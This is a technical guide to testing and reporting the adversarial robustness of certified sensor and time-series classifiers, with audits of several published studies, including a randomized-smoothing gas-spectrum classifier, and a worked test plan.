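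The attacks were PGD with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 1.00. All the smoothed classifiers used σ = 0.4 and 1,000 noisy copies. The table shows the share of series that remained correctly classified, which is one minus the attack success rate the paper reports. "Masked" refers to the version that masks segments.

| Dataset | Classifier | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | Not smoothed | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
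| ChlorineConcentration | Smoothed | 45% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| ChlorineConcentration | Smoothed and masked | 74% | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| CricketX | Not smoothed | 78% | 57% | 43% | 33% |
| CricketX | Smoothed | 88% | 82% | 76% | 68% |
| CricketX | Smoothed and masked | 91% | 80% | 69% | 61% |

The paper defines its success rate as the proportion of samples misclassified because of the perturbation, but doesn't say whether this is a proportion of all samples or only of those classified correctly before the attack. The figures suggest the latter. The masked classifier misclassified about 40% of the chlorine series before any attack, but the attack success rate at 0.25 was only 26%, so the rate can't include existing errors. At 1.00 the rate was 87%, which can't be the share of all series that the attack turned from right to wrong, because only about 60% were right to begin with.

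On this reading, the smoothed chlorine classifier correctly classified about 59% of all series when there was no attack, 27% at an attack budget of 0.25 and 2% at 1.00. The smoothed CricketX classifier's accuracy at 1.00 was between 49% and 58%. The range is wide because the study tested three network designs with different accuracies and did not state which one it attacked.

A budget of 1.00 lies outside every certificate because, with σ = 0.4, 1,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the standard formula gives a radius of at most 0.985. Certified accuracy at 1.00 is therefore zero for both datasets. Under attack at that budget, the smoothed classifier kept 68% of its correct answers on CricketX but only 4% on ChlorineConcentration, a difference that the certificate alone could not have revealed.

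Smaller attack budgets exceeded some certified radii but not others. The average certified radius of the smoothed classifiers was between 0.24 and 0.49 on ChlorineConcentration, depending on the design, and between 0.80 and 0.83 on CricketX. A budget of 0.50 was therefore beyond the average radius on ChlorineConcentration but well within it on CricketX. Much of the difference in survival at that budget reflects what the certificates already guaranteed.

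An average radius can give a rough guarantee when a paper doesn't report certified accuracy at the budget it attacks. If no CricketX radius exceeds 0.985 and the average is at least 0.798, at most about a quarter of the series can have radii below 0.25. The other three-quarters must survive any attack with that budget, apart from the few whose certificates may be wrong by chance. The attack left 88% correct, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack with that budget lies between about 75% and 88%.

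This calculation assumes that the average covers only the correctly classified series. Many studies also include misclassified series and count their radius as zero, but the averages in this paper are too high for that. On ChlorineConcentration with σ = 1.6, the classifiers were right about 55% of the time and the largest possible radius was 3.94, so counting errors as zero would limit the average to about 2.2. The paper reports averages between 2.86 and 3.75.

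The radii may also be slightly too large. For a simulated dataset with σ = 0.1, the paper reports an average radius of 0.248, but 1,000 unanimous votes can certify at most 0.246 under the standard formula. The older formula in the paper's algorithm would certify only about 0.20. This does not affect the conclusion about the largest budget, because even a radius of 2.48σ is only 0.99 when σ = 0.4. Anyone using the published radii as guarantees should recompute them.

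A larger certified radius did not always mean that a larger share of correct answers survived beyond it. On CricketX, masking segments increased the average radius for all three network designs, but at a budget of 1.00, only 61% of the masked classifier's correct answers survived, compared with 68% without masking. The test set has only 390 series, so the difference is roughly 20 series and could partly be chance. On ChlorineConcentration, masking improved both the average radius and survival at every budget.

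All these survival rates are upper limits on true robustness. The paper does not give the number of attack steps or state whether the attack averaged its gradients over noisy copies. An attack that used a single noisy copy for each gradient could have missed many harmful perturbations, which would make smoothing look more effective than it is.

An attack with a budget of 0.25 on unsmoothed classifiers, which had no certificates, changed 98% of the correct answers on ChlorineConcentration but only 22% on CricketX. Because these results differ so much, neither can predict how a classifier for heart recordings, radar returns or an electronic nose would behave. The ImageNet percentages cannot predict this either.

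### Rotations seen by a camera and lidar

Some certificates cover a range of physical changes, so their limit is an angle or a distance instead of a norm. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies systems that combine a camera with lidar to detect the car in front. The attacker can rotate that car or move it further away, which changes both the camera image and the lidar points. These systems detect objects and estimate their positions, so the results are not classification accuracies.

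The method adds Gaussian noise of a different size to each sensor's data and takes the median of the system's outputs over many noisy copies. It then tests a grid of angles and calculates how much the two sensors' data can change between neighbouring grid points. Suppose the data at every angle in the range differ from those at some grid point by at most 0.3 times the camera's noise level for the camera, and 0.4 times the lidar's for the lidar. The combined difference is at most √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. To prove that the median confidence stays above 80% throughout the range, about 69% of the noisy copies at every grid point must give a confidence above 80%. The 19 percentage points beyond the 50% needed for a median allow for the untested angles.

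Huang and colleagues tested 62 driving scenarios from the CARLA simulator. For rotations of up to apparently 30 degrees (the paper prints "30%"), they could certify that a combined system detected the car with at least 80% confidence in every scenario. They could certify an accurate position in 33 scenarios (53%). A position counts as accurate if the predicted and actual boxes around the car share at least half of their combined volume.

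These figures are lower bounds from a certificate, so the 29 scenarios without a position guarantee are not known to be failures. The figures also don't show what happens to detection at 31 degrees. A tester could find out by rotating the simulated car in small steps and running the smoothed system at each angle. This doesn't need a gradient search because the angle is the only parameter, but it could still miss a failure between two tested angles.

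Testing inside the certified range is also useful because the proof assumes that, within each small interval of angles, the sensor data change no more than they do at the ends of the interval. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption empirically but did not prove it for every scene. A failure between two grid points could therefore mean that the assumption is false for that scene, even if the certifier's code and sampling are correct.

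A rotation certificate also does not cover other kinds of change. For example, it does not cover a car that is both rotated and moved further away unless the certifier has tested a grid of both changes together. The tester should therefore record which physical changes the certificate covers and how large they can be.

### Certificates on wrong answers

An input outside the original input's certified radius can be misclassified and still have a certified radius of its own. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the misclassified input, so a larger radius means a stronger attack.

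A misclassified input's certified radius can be no larger than its distance from the original input minus the original's certified radius, because two certified regions with different answers cannot overlap. If a spectrum has a certified radius of 0.4, a misclassified version at a distance of 0.6 can have a radius of at most 0.2. At a distance of 1.6, the limit is 1.2, three times the original radius. A misclassified input far from the original can therefore have a much larger certified radius than the original, and an alarm that treats a large radius as a sign of a correct answer would not flag it.

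Large certificates can accompany poor accuracy even without an attack. In the time-series study, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 on ChlorineConcentration increased the average certified radius from less than 0.2 to around 3, but accuracy fell to between 54% and 55% for nearly every combination of network design and smoothing method. Such similar accuracies suggest that most of the models assigned nearly every series to the same class. If so, the misclassified series probably had certificates about as large as the correctly classified ones did.

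## Reporting attack strength and accuracy

The study that attacked smoothed classifiers on chlorine and motion recordings does not clearly explain what its percentages mean. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031 when the attacker has full access to the model. A claim about a certified sensor classifier also needs to state the certificate's settings and the signal's units, because the result depends on both.

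### The minimum report

The table lists the information a reader needs, with values from an invented test. In this test, a monitor classifies factory pumps as normal, unbalanced or worn, using vibration recordings of 400 readings each.

| Item | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Test set | 200 recordings, each from a different pump; 188 classified correctly without an attack |
| Norm and units | ℓ2, in normalised units of 2 m/s² |
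| Where the perturbation enters | After the software rescales the recording and before the certifier adds noise |
| Attacker's knowledge | The whole model, σ and the voting rule |
| Certificate | Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, N = 1,000 and α = 0.001; the largest possible radius is 1.23 |
| Distribution of R(x) | All 188 correct recordings have a certificate; quartiles of about 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 |
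| Budgets | 0.25 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, or 0.33 to 2 times the median radius |
| Attack | PGD on the average probability, with 100 steps, 5 restarts and 1,000 noise samples per gradient |
| Final vote | 1,000 new noisy copies; abstentions counted separately |

Physical units let an engineer judge whether a budget is realistic. A budget of 1.25 corresponds to an ℓ2 change of 2.5 m/s², or a root-mean-square change of 0.125 m/s² per reading, which the engineer can compare with the accelerometer's noise.

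The report should also give each budget as a multiple of the certified radius. A budget of 1.25 is more than five times the radius for the 18 correctly classified recordings with radii below 0.25, but at most 1.25 times the radius for the 52 with radii of at least 1.0. If the tester scales the budgets to R(x) instead, the report should give the resulting range of absolute sizes.

The budget limits how much the attacker may change the readings, while the attack's strength determines how thoroughly it searches within that limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting one curve of accuracy against budget and another of accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. For the pump monitor, the second curve might show accuracy at a budget of 1.0 after 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. If accuracy is still falling at 200 steps, the 100-step figure overstates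 the monitor's accuracy at that budget.

The first curve shows how quickly a model deteriorates, which accuracy at one budget does not, and it makes models easier to compare. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats this curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness. In *Adversarial robustness assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2022) compared image classifiers only at matching perturbation levels and found that a model's robustness can vary considerably with the norm. Someone comparing two pump monitors should therefore use the same budgets, norm and signal stage for both.

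The report should also state what the attacker knows and wants. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow the defender to keep some values secret, such as new random numbers drawn for each input. An attacker of the pump monitor would therefore know σ but not the noise in the next vote. They also point out that only some errors may matter, such as a malware detector labelling a malicious program as harmless. For the pump monitor, the equivalent error is classifying a worn pump as normal, so the report should count those errors separately.

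A paper can answer every item on a reporting checklist and still leave out details the reader needs. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes answers to Carlini and colleagues' checklist, which requires a precise threat model. A threat model should describe the attacker, but the paper's answer mostly lists components that the defence does not have, such as a detector or a denoiser. A reader can't recover a norm or a budget from that answer.

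*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests that releasing the code and the trained model may be the most useful step. The tester should also release the perturbed recordings so that others can repeat the final vote. Du and colleagues retested saved images and found that an earlier attack's success had been overstated.

### Denominators

Two percentages from the same attack can differ because they divide by different numbers of inputs. The table gives the denominator of each measure.

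| Measure | Inputs counted | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | Classified correctly | All test inputs |
| Certified accuracy at r | Classified correctly, with R(x) of at least r | All test inputs |
| Accuracy under attack at r | Classified correctly both before and after the attack | All test inputs |
| Certification gap at r | Survived the attack but have no certificate at r | All test inputs |
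| Abstention rate at r | Received no answer in the final vote | All test inputs |
| Attack success rate at r | Changed from a right answer to a wrong one | Inputs classified correctly without an attack |
| Break rate at k | Changed from a right answer to a wrong one within k times R(x) | Correctly classified inputs with a certificate |

Carlini and colleagues note that papers also define an adversarial example differently. Some require the original input to be classified correctly, while others count any change of answer. Suppose an attack on the pump monitor with a budget of 1.0 turns 66 of the 188 correct answers into wrong ones and also changes 10 of the 12 answers that were already wrong. Accuracy falls by 33 percentage points, the attack succeeds on 35% of the correctly classified recordings, and it changes 38% of all answers.

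Alanazi and Alshammari (2026) report two of these measures side by side in *Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments*. They built an uncertified model that runs on a sensor's own microcontroller and detects attacks on industrial networks. They tested it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by a fixed amount, in a single step, in the direction that increases the model's loss. The amount was 0.03, on inputs scaled from 0 to 1.

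The model's accuracy was 94.3% without an attack. Under FGSM, the attack success rate was 38.9% and the accuracy was 58.2%. These two figures need not add up to 100% because the success rate is a share of the inputs that the model classified correctly without the attack, whereas the accuracy is a share of the whole test set.

Multiplying the accuracy without an attack by the share of correct answers that survived gives the accuracy under attack. Here, 94.3% × 61.1% gives 57.6%, slightly less than the reported 58.2%. The other 0.6 points are probably inputs that the model originally got wrong but classified correctly after the perturbation, since Alanazi and Alshammari include such inputs in their accuracy. The table's definition excludes them because they did not withstand the attack, so accuracy under attack is 57.6%.

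The same multiplication shows a small inconsistency in the results for three other models. One had an accuracy of 93.8% and an attack success rate of 71.2%, so at least 27.0% of all inputs should have stayed correctly classified, but the reported accuracy under attack is 26.4%. The other two fall short by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Accuracy under attack can exceed the product if the attack happens to correct some misclassified inputs, but it can't be lower, so the figures may come from different runs.

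The 38.9% success rate should also be reported with the name of the attack, FGSM. When Alanazi and Alshammari used ten steps of PGD with the same budget, the success rate rose to 47.3%, which leaves about 49.7% of the test set correct. The average also hides differences between classes. Under FGSM, accuracy was 60.0% for the three most common classes and 50.9% for the three rarest.

The result depends even more on which of the device's defenses the attacker can bypass. The device includes a monitor that rounds the model's outputs and limits queries when incoming data drift from the training data. Without this monitor, the FGSM success rate was 66.8%, which would leave about 31% of the test set correct. An attacker who computes gradients on a private copy of the model might avoid both restrictions. Alanazi and Alshammari acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knows the monitor's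 threshold.

### Abstentions

A smoothed classifier can abstain instead of predicting a class, and a report can count abstentions in several ways. With σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was correct on 65% of unaltered images, abstained on 12%, and was wrong on 23%. Its accuracy is 65% if the report counts abstentions as errors, 74% if it excludes them, and 77% if it counts them as acceptable answers.

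The choice affects an attack result in the same way. Suppose that after an attack with a budget of 1.25, the pump monitor classifies 92 recordings correctly, abstains on 24 and misclassifies 84.

| Treatment of abstentions | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 92/200 | 46% |
| Left out | 92/176 | 52% |
| Safe refusals | 116/200 | 58% |
| Reported separately | 92, 24 and 84 out of 200 | 46% correct, 12% abstained, 42% wrong |

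Reporting all three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstained) is best because readers can then calculate whichever figure suits their use. An abstention may be safe if an engineer inspects the pump after each one, although an attacker who can force abstentions can waste the engineer's time. If the monitor stays silent when it abstains, an abstention on a worn pump is as dangerous as a wrong answer. Leaving abstentions out is the least useful option because a classifier could then improve its score by abstaining on difficult recordings.

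The attack's goal should match how the report counts abstentions. An attack that stops once the classifier no longer gives the right answer may stop at an abstention that a few more steps would have turned into an error. The 58% would then overstate how often the monitor avoids wrong answers. To support that figure, the tester needs to rerun the attack and continue until the final vote returns a wrong class or the search runs out of steps.

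The final vote also varies from run to run. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which describes AutoAttack, tests a randomized defence by classifying the same perturbed inputs five times and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy. When it combines several attacks, it keeps, for each input, the perturbation that the model misclassified most often. A large standard deviation in the pump test would show that the votes on many recordings are close to a tie, so the final vote needs more noisy copies.

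### Reading the two accuracies together

The next table gives invented results for the 200 recordings. Abstentions count as errors, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Budget | Multiple of the median radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94% | 94% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 85% | 91% | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 48% | 75% | 27 |
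| 1.00 | 1.33 | 26% | 61% | 35 |
| 1.25 | 1.67 | 0% | 46% | 46 |
| 1.50 | 2.00 | 0% | 30% | 30 |

At a budget of 1.00, 52 recordings have a certificate and 122 survived the attack. The 70 that survived without a certificate account for the 35-point gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The true robust accuracy on these recordings is therefore between 26% and 61%, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong.

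Certified accuracy drops from 26% to zero at 1.25 because that budget is above the sampling limit of 1.23. Accuracy under attack falls by only 15 points over the same step, about as much as over the neighbouring steps, so the model's behaviour does not change suddenly there. The report should note that the zeros occur at budgets above the limit, so that readers don't mistake them for failures.

Certified accuracy is zero at budgets of 1.25 and 1.50, so the gap at each budget equals accuracy under attack. The gap narrows from 46 to 30 points only because the attack breaks more recordings, not because the certificates are tighter. Reporting the gap alone would make the result at 1.50 look better than the result at 1.25.

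### Margins of error

The 46% at 1.25 comes from 92 of 200 recordings, and another 200 from similar pumps would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error of the 46% is √(0.46 × 0.54/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, either side of 46%, from 39% to 53%.

This interval accounts for the choice of recordings but not for weaknesses in the attack. The certified accuracy at 1.25 is zero whichever recordings are chosen, because no recording can be certified beyond 1.23.

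An estimate of true robust accuracy for all pumps of this kind has to combine both intervals. At a budget of 1.00, the interval for certified accuracy starts at about 20%, and the interval for accuracy under attack ends at about 68%. True robust accuracy therefore lies between about 20% and 68% at roughly 95% confidence, a wider range than the 26% to 61% for the recordings in the test.

Comparing two monitors requires the results for individual recordings as well as the totals. Suppose a second monitor survives the same attack at 1.25 on 104 recordings, 12 more than the first. If only the second monitor survives on 20 recordings and only the first on 8, two equally robust monitors would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If the split is 52 to 40, they would do so more than 20% of the time. The difference is 6 percentage points in both cases, but only the first case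 is reasonable evidence that the second monitor is better.

The standard-error formula fails when the attack breaks nothing. Suppose the tester attacks 36 certified recordings at 1.1 times their radii and none of the answers change. The formula gives a margin of zero, as if the break rate were known exactly. But if the true break rate is p, the chance of seeing no breaks in 36 recordings is (1 − p)³⁶, which falls to 5% only when

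p = 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.080.

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true break rate of up to 8%. This 8% limit is the upper version of the Clopper-Pearson bound that certifiers use when counting votes, which Voráček defines for any number of successes. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 independent recordings without a break.

Test sets often contain small groups, such as 36 worn pumps in a set of 200 recordings. A report that gives a separate result for such a group should also give a separate interval for that group.

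### What one weak attack can support

In *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, Kulothungan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at several budgets using only FGSM. They trained a linear classifier on 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits as a stand-in for a camera that reads gauges or signs. It classified 94.9% of the 450 test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 92.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, 85.8% at 0.05, 68.4% at 0.1, 19.1% at 0.2 and 0.2% at 0.3, where 1 is the full range of a pixel.

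A perturbation that changes a correct answer proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, even if the attack that found it is crude. At a budget of 0.1, FGSM changed 119 of the 427 correct answers, so true robust accuracy on these images is at most 68.4%. At 0.3, it changed 426 of them, so the classifier is almost completely vulnerable at that budget.

The 92.2% of images that survive at 0.02 provide much weaker evidence, because they show only that a single step in one direction failed. FGSM combines the nine wrong classes into one direction, so it may fail on an image where a perturbation aimed at a single class would succeed. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* includes a checklist item against using FGSM, and meets it with attacks of 20 and 100 steps and another optimisation attack.

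A tester could have avoided the uncertainty for this classifier by computing the distance exactly, because the scores are linear. The ℓ∞ distance to each wrong class is the score lead over that class divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. The smallest of the nine distances is D(x), provided that the perturbed pixels may go outside their normal range. The same calculation gave 0.25 for the toy gas sensor.

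Kulothungan and colleagues also tested no budgets between 0.1 and 0.2, the most informative part of the curve. Nearly half of the test images (222 of 450) failed somewhere in that range. Measurements at 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18 would have shown whether the failures were gradual or sudden.

Kulothungan and colleagues suggest that changes that would look subtle in a physical setting could make an undefended vision model fail almost completely. Their experiment doesn't support this, because an attack budget of 0.2 lets every pixel change by up to a fifth of its range, and they tested neither physical objects nor whether people would notice the changes. They do describe the experiment as a proxy and its results as a baseline for a model without defences. The experiment involved one training run, no physical sensor data and no certificate, so it can't be used to predict how a certified sensor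 classifier would behave.

### Wording the result

Each pair of sentences below describes the same invented pump test.

| Claims too much | Correct |
|---|---|
| "The monitor is robust to perturbations of 1.25." | "46% of the recordings survived this attack at 1.25; none had a certificate at that size." |
| "The monitor has no robustness above 1.23." | "With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 1,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 1.23." |
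| "The monitor's robust accuracy at 1.00 is 61%." | "Robust accuracy at 1.00 on these recordings is between 26%, from the certificates, and 61%, from the attack." |
| "No attack succeeds at 1.1 times the radius." | "This attack broke none of 36 certified recordings at 1.1 times their radii, so its true break rate could be up to 8%." |
| "The attack defeated the certificates of 66 recordings." | "The attack broke 66 recordings at 1.00, all of which had certified radii below 1.00." |

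The last correct sentence depends on a check of each recording's radius.

Carlini and colleagues apply the same standard to defences in general, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that anyone who tests a defence outside its stated conditions say so. Every result beyond the certified radius should therefore be reported with the number of recordings certified at that attack budget.

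## A worked audit of a certified gas classifier

VOC-certifire identifies gases from their absorption spectra and is certified using randomized smoothing. Sy, Al Ibrahim and Farooq (2024) describe it in *VOC-Certifire*, and Sy (2025) reprints the study in his dissertation, *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection in Complex Environments*. The published results include certified accuracy at a range of radii but no attacks, so readers can't tell how the classifier behaves beyond its certified radius.

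### Twelve gases and four models

The classifier distinguishes twelve volatile organic compounds (VOCs), such as ethanol, by how they absorb radiation between 220 and 330 GHz. Each spectrum has 229 absorbance values. A gas's spectrum changes with pressure because collisions between molecules widen the absorption lines. Sy and colleagues simulated the twelve gases at pressures from 0.1 to 16.5 Torr (at most about 2% of atmospheric pressure) and kept 591 of the spectra for testing. They also tested on 36 spectra measured by another group, six for each of six gases.

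They compared four models. VOC-net was trained on 1,377 simulated spectra covering the whole pressure range, and VOC-lite was trained on only twelve, one for each gas at 1 Torr. VOC-plus was trained on 12,000 altered copies of those twelve spectra, with added noise, shifted baselines and broadened lines. To imitate a change in pressure or temperature, the broadening replaces each reading with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights from a Voigt profile, a standard line shape for gases.

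VOC-certifire uses VOC-plus as its base classifier and takes its vote over copies of the test spectrum with the same kinds of alteration.

| Model | Accuracy on simulated spectra | Errors on 36 measured spectra | Accuracy implied by the errors | Published accuracy on measured spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC-net | 97.4% | 3 | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| VOC-lite | 47.5% | 30 | 16.7% | 50.2% |
| VOC-plus | 81.7% | 18 | 50.0% | 65% |
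| VOC-certifire | 99% | 1 | 97.2% | 94% |

Smoothing usually lowers accuracy, but here the vote raised accuracy on simulated spectra from 81.7% to 99%, probably because VOC-plus was trained only on altered spectra. The altered copies would then resemble its training data more closely than the original spectrum does.

This makes VOC-plus an especially poor target for an attack. Without any perturbation, it misclassifies at least 17% of the simulated spectra, all of which VOC-certifire classifies correctly. These errors would be counted as successful attacks.

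### Error counts that do not match the accuracies

The last two columns of the table should agree, but they differ for every model. Each error among the 36 spectra lowers accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The published 94% would fit two errors instead of one, and 88.8% would fit four instead of three. The other two figures, 65% and 50.2%, do not correspond to any whole number of errors. The dissertation repeats both the counts and the percentages.

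Averaging differently does not explain the mismatch. Each of the six gases has six spectra, so averaging the accuracy gas by gas gives the same result as counting all 36 spectra together. Sy defines accuracy with a formula that also counts true negatives, such as correctly not answering "ethanol" for a methanol spectrum. With twelve gases, that formula would give VOC-plus 91.7%, even further from the published 65%.

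VOC-certifire has the best result in both columns, but its lead over VOC-plus is 47 points according to the error counts and 29 according to the published accuracies. An auditor should recount the errors from saved predictions to determine which column is right.

Even with a correct count, one error in 36 spectra would leave a 95% interval for accuracy of about 85% to almost 100%. The spectra also come from only six gases, so 18 errors could mean that VOC-plus always misclassifies three of them. Sy and colleagues describe VOC-certifire's accuracy as comparable to VOC-net's, and a difference of one error versus three can't support a stronger claim.

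VOC-certifire's published precision on the simulated spectra is 100%, although its accuracy is 99%. Precision is the share of a model's answers for a given gas that are correct. Any wrong answer lowers the precision for some gas, so either the 100% is rounded up or some of the other 1% are abstentions, which the paper does not report.

### What the certification tests covered

Sy and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against the ℓ2 radius while changing one setting at a time. Changing σ, with 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, produced the usual trade-off between radius and accuracy. Using more copies increased the radii.

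Changing the confidence level had little effect, as the formula predicts. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01, which allows ten times as many wrong certificates, increases the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify only from 2.46σ to 2.61σ.

They also tried several types of noise and found similar certified accuracy for types not used in training. However, the usual radius formula is valid only for Gaussian noise. If the noise on each reading is uniform with the same standard deviation σ, and all 1,000 copies agree, the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 2.46σ. Yet for some base classifiers that would produce the same vote, changing one reading by just over 1.71σ is enough to change the answer. If the published curves apply the Gaussian formula to other noise types, they show how stable the votes were, but their radii are not guarantees.

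None of these tests is an attack. The supplement, which covers performance metrics, computing requirements and other operating conditions, contains no attacks, and neither does the matching appendix in the dissertation. The paper nevertheless concludes that VOC-certifire ensures "consistent predictions even under unforeseen adversarial attacks". A valid certificate supports that claim only for perturbations smaller than R(x).

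The university's own account, in KAUST Discovery, adds that the model can report a confidence level for its answer. Neither a large majority nor a large radius shows that the answer is right.

### Which classifier the certificate covers

The theorem that Sy and colleagues cite covers a vote over copies of the input that differ only by Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. VOC-certifire votes over copies that also have broadened lines and shifted baselines. The certified-accuracy curves could therefore describe either VOC-certifire or a second classifier that uses the same network but adds only Gaussian noise.

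If the curves come from a vote with noise alone, the certificates may be valid, but the 99% accuracy belongs to a different classifier and can't be quoted alongside those radii. To check for this, look at the certified accuracy close to a radius of zero, which can't exceed the accuracy of the classifier that was certified. If a noise-only vote is right on 85% of the spectra, for example, its curve must start at 85% or lower.

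If the curves come from the full vote, the certificates may still be valid, depending on the order in which the software alters each copy. If it adds the noise first, the broadening and the baseline shift count as part of the base classifier. The formula still holds in that case, because the theorem allows a random base classifier as long as it treats each copy independently.

Suppose instead that the software broadens the spectrum first and adds the noise last. An attacker's perturbation δ then goes through the broadening too. Averaging neighbouring readings with positive weights that sum to 1 cannot increase the ℓ2 size of δ, so δ is no larger when the noise is added. For any one amount of broadening, the winning gas's share of the votes falls from p to no less than

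Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This expression is convex in p, so its average over all the amounts of broadening is at least its value at the average p. The usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), is therefore still safe.

Rescaling is the first of two details that could invalidate this argument. If broadening halves the tallest peak and the software then rescales the copy to a peak of 1 before adding noise, the rescaling can double the perturbation, and the safe radius is at most half as large.

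The noise level, σ, varied between copies when VOC-plus was trained. If it also varies in the vote, the certification argument holds only for the smallest σ used. With σ between 0.01 and 0.25, the largest radius that 1,000 copies could certify would be 0.025. A developer who used the largest σ in the formula would report a radius of up to 0.62.

A valid certificate for the full vote would still cover only changes added to the readings, so including broadened copies in the vote does not certify the classifier against changes in pressure. The certificate covers a new pressure only if that pressure moves the spectrum by less than R(x).

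### When a radius rests on a broken assumption

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, tested what happens when a vote does not meet the theorem's assumptions. They smoothed image classifiers by rotating each copy of an image by a random angle instead of adding noise to its pixels. The usual formula then gives a radius in degrees, provided that rotating an image twice has the same effect as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles. Digital images do not quite satisfy this condition, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and slightly blurs the image.

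Fischer and colleagues computed the radius anyway for 30 CIFAR-10 images, tried random rotations inside it, and found failures for 14 of the images. With a 1% failure probability for each certificate, fewer than one image would be expected to fail by chance.

They then retrained the network on images with blacked-out corners, where rotation loses information, and 10 images still failed. Finally, they restored the theorem's assumption by replacing each pair of successive rotations with a single rotation by the combined angle, and all the failures disappeared. The network and the images stayed the same in this last comparison, so the broken assumption caused the failures.

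On four other image collections, the same test found failures for at most one image in 30. A certificate that rests on a false assumption can therefore appear to hold on one dataset and fail on nearly half of another. If an audit of VOC-certifire finds no failures on a few gases, that isn't evidence that the extra alterations are harmless.

Valid certificates for rotation were much weaker. Fischer and colleagues obtained them by bounding the interpolation error and requiring the base classifier to withstand it. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees was 25%. The version without a valid certificate had kept 85% accuracy against the most harmful of 100 random rotations of each image, although the networks differed and the rotations targeted the base classifier.

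Their theorem also shows which of VOC-certifire's alterations could have their own certificates. It applies to any change whose parameters add up when the change is repeated. Broadening nearly qualifies, because broadening a line twice has the same effect as broadening it once by a larger amount. However, the theorem uses parameters drawn from a normal distribution, which includes negative values, and a negative value would have to sharpen the line. The theorem therefore gives no certified range of pressures.

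Baseline shifts do qualify. Suppose each copy receives independent noise of standard deviation σ on every reading, plus one normally distributed offset of standard deviation s that is the same for all d readings. The general form of the theorem then guarantees the answer against a uniform baseline shift of up to

√(s² + σ²/d) · Φ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.25, d = 229 and no random offset, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies covers a baseline shift of 0.041. Adding a random offset with s = 0.05 raises this to 0.13. A baseline rise of 0.05, too large for any certificate in the earlier example with this σ, would then be covered whenever the lower bound on pA is at least 0.83. Sy and colleagues could therefore get a useful guarantee from one of their alterations if they draw the offsets from a normal distribution.

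The follow-up study, *Robust one-shot spectroscopic multi-component gas mixture detection via randomized smoothing* (2024), extends the method to gas mixtures. It adds fictitious spectra to the training data to imitate unknown interfering gases. According to its abstract, the models "significantly outperform undefended baselines", but this performance comparison does not establish what the certificates cover.

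Gas mixtures also complicate the guarantee. If a model gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each of twelve gases, each answer has its own radius, and the complete list is guaranteed to be stable only within the smallest radius. With α = 0.001 for each answer, the chance that at least one of the twelve certificates is wrong could reach 1.2%.

### The claim about every larger perturbation

Sy and colleagues illustrate their certificate with a flat boundary between two classes. They state that for every size r greater than R, some perturbation of size r changes the smoothed classifier's answer. This is true of the boundary in their drawing, but they do not show it for VOC-certifire, which has twelve classes and a nonlinear network. The tightness theorem implies only that some classifier with the same votes would change its answer. They correctly conclude that the guarantee stops at R.

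An attack can test the stronger claim. If the claim held for VOC-certifire, a good attack at 1.1 times the certified radius would break almost every certified spectrum, as long as the certifier used enough copies to estimate the votes closely. The tester should leave out spectra with unanimous votes, because the number of copies limits their certified radii.

### A test plan

Sy and colleagues have put the model online, and it has only 18,246 trainable parameters, so a thorough test would take little compute. The plan below assumes σ = 0.25, which the tester should replace with the value the developers used for the 99% result.

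1. **Identify the classifier.** Record σ, the number of copies, the order of the alterations, the range of each one and the point at which the software normalises the spectrum. Check the input length as well. The paper gives 229 readings, but the layer sizes in Sy's dissertation imply 251.
2. **Separate the effects of the vote.** Measure accuracy on the same spectra with no vote, with noise alone, with noise and baseline shifts, and with all three alterations. This shows how much of the 99% depends on broadening.
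3. **Certify a test set.** Use the 36 measured spectra and 120 simulated ones, ten for each gas, spread across the pressure range. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 0.95. Certify the noise-only vote and the full vote separately.
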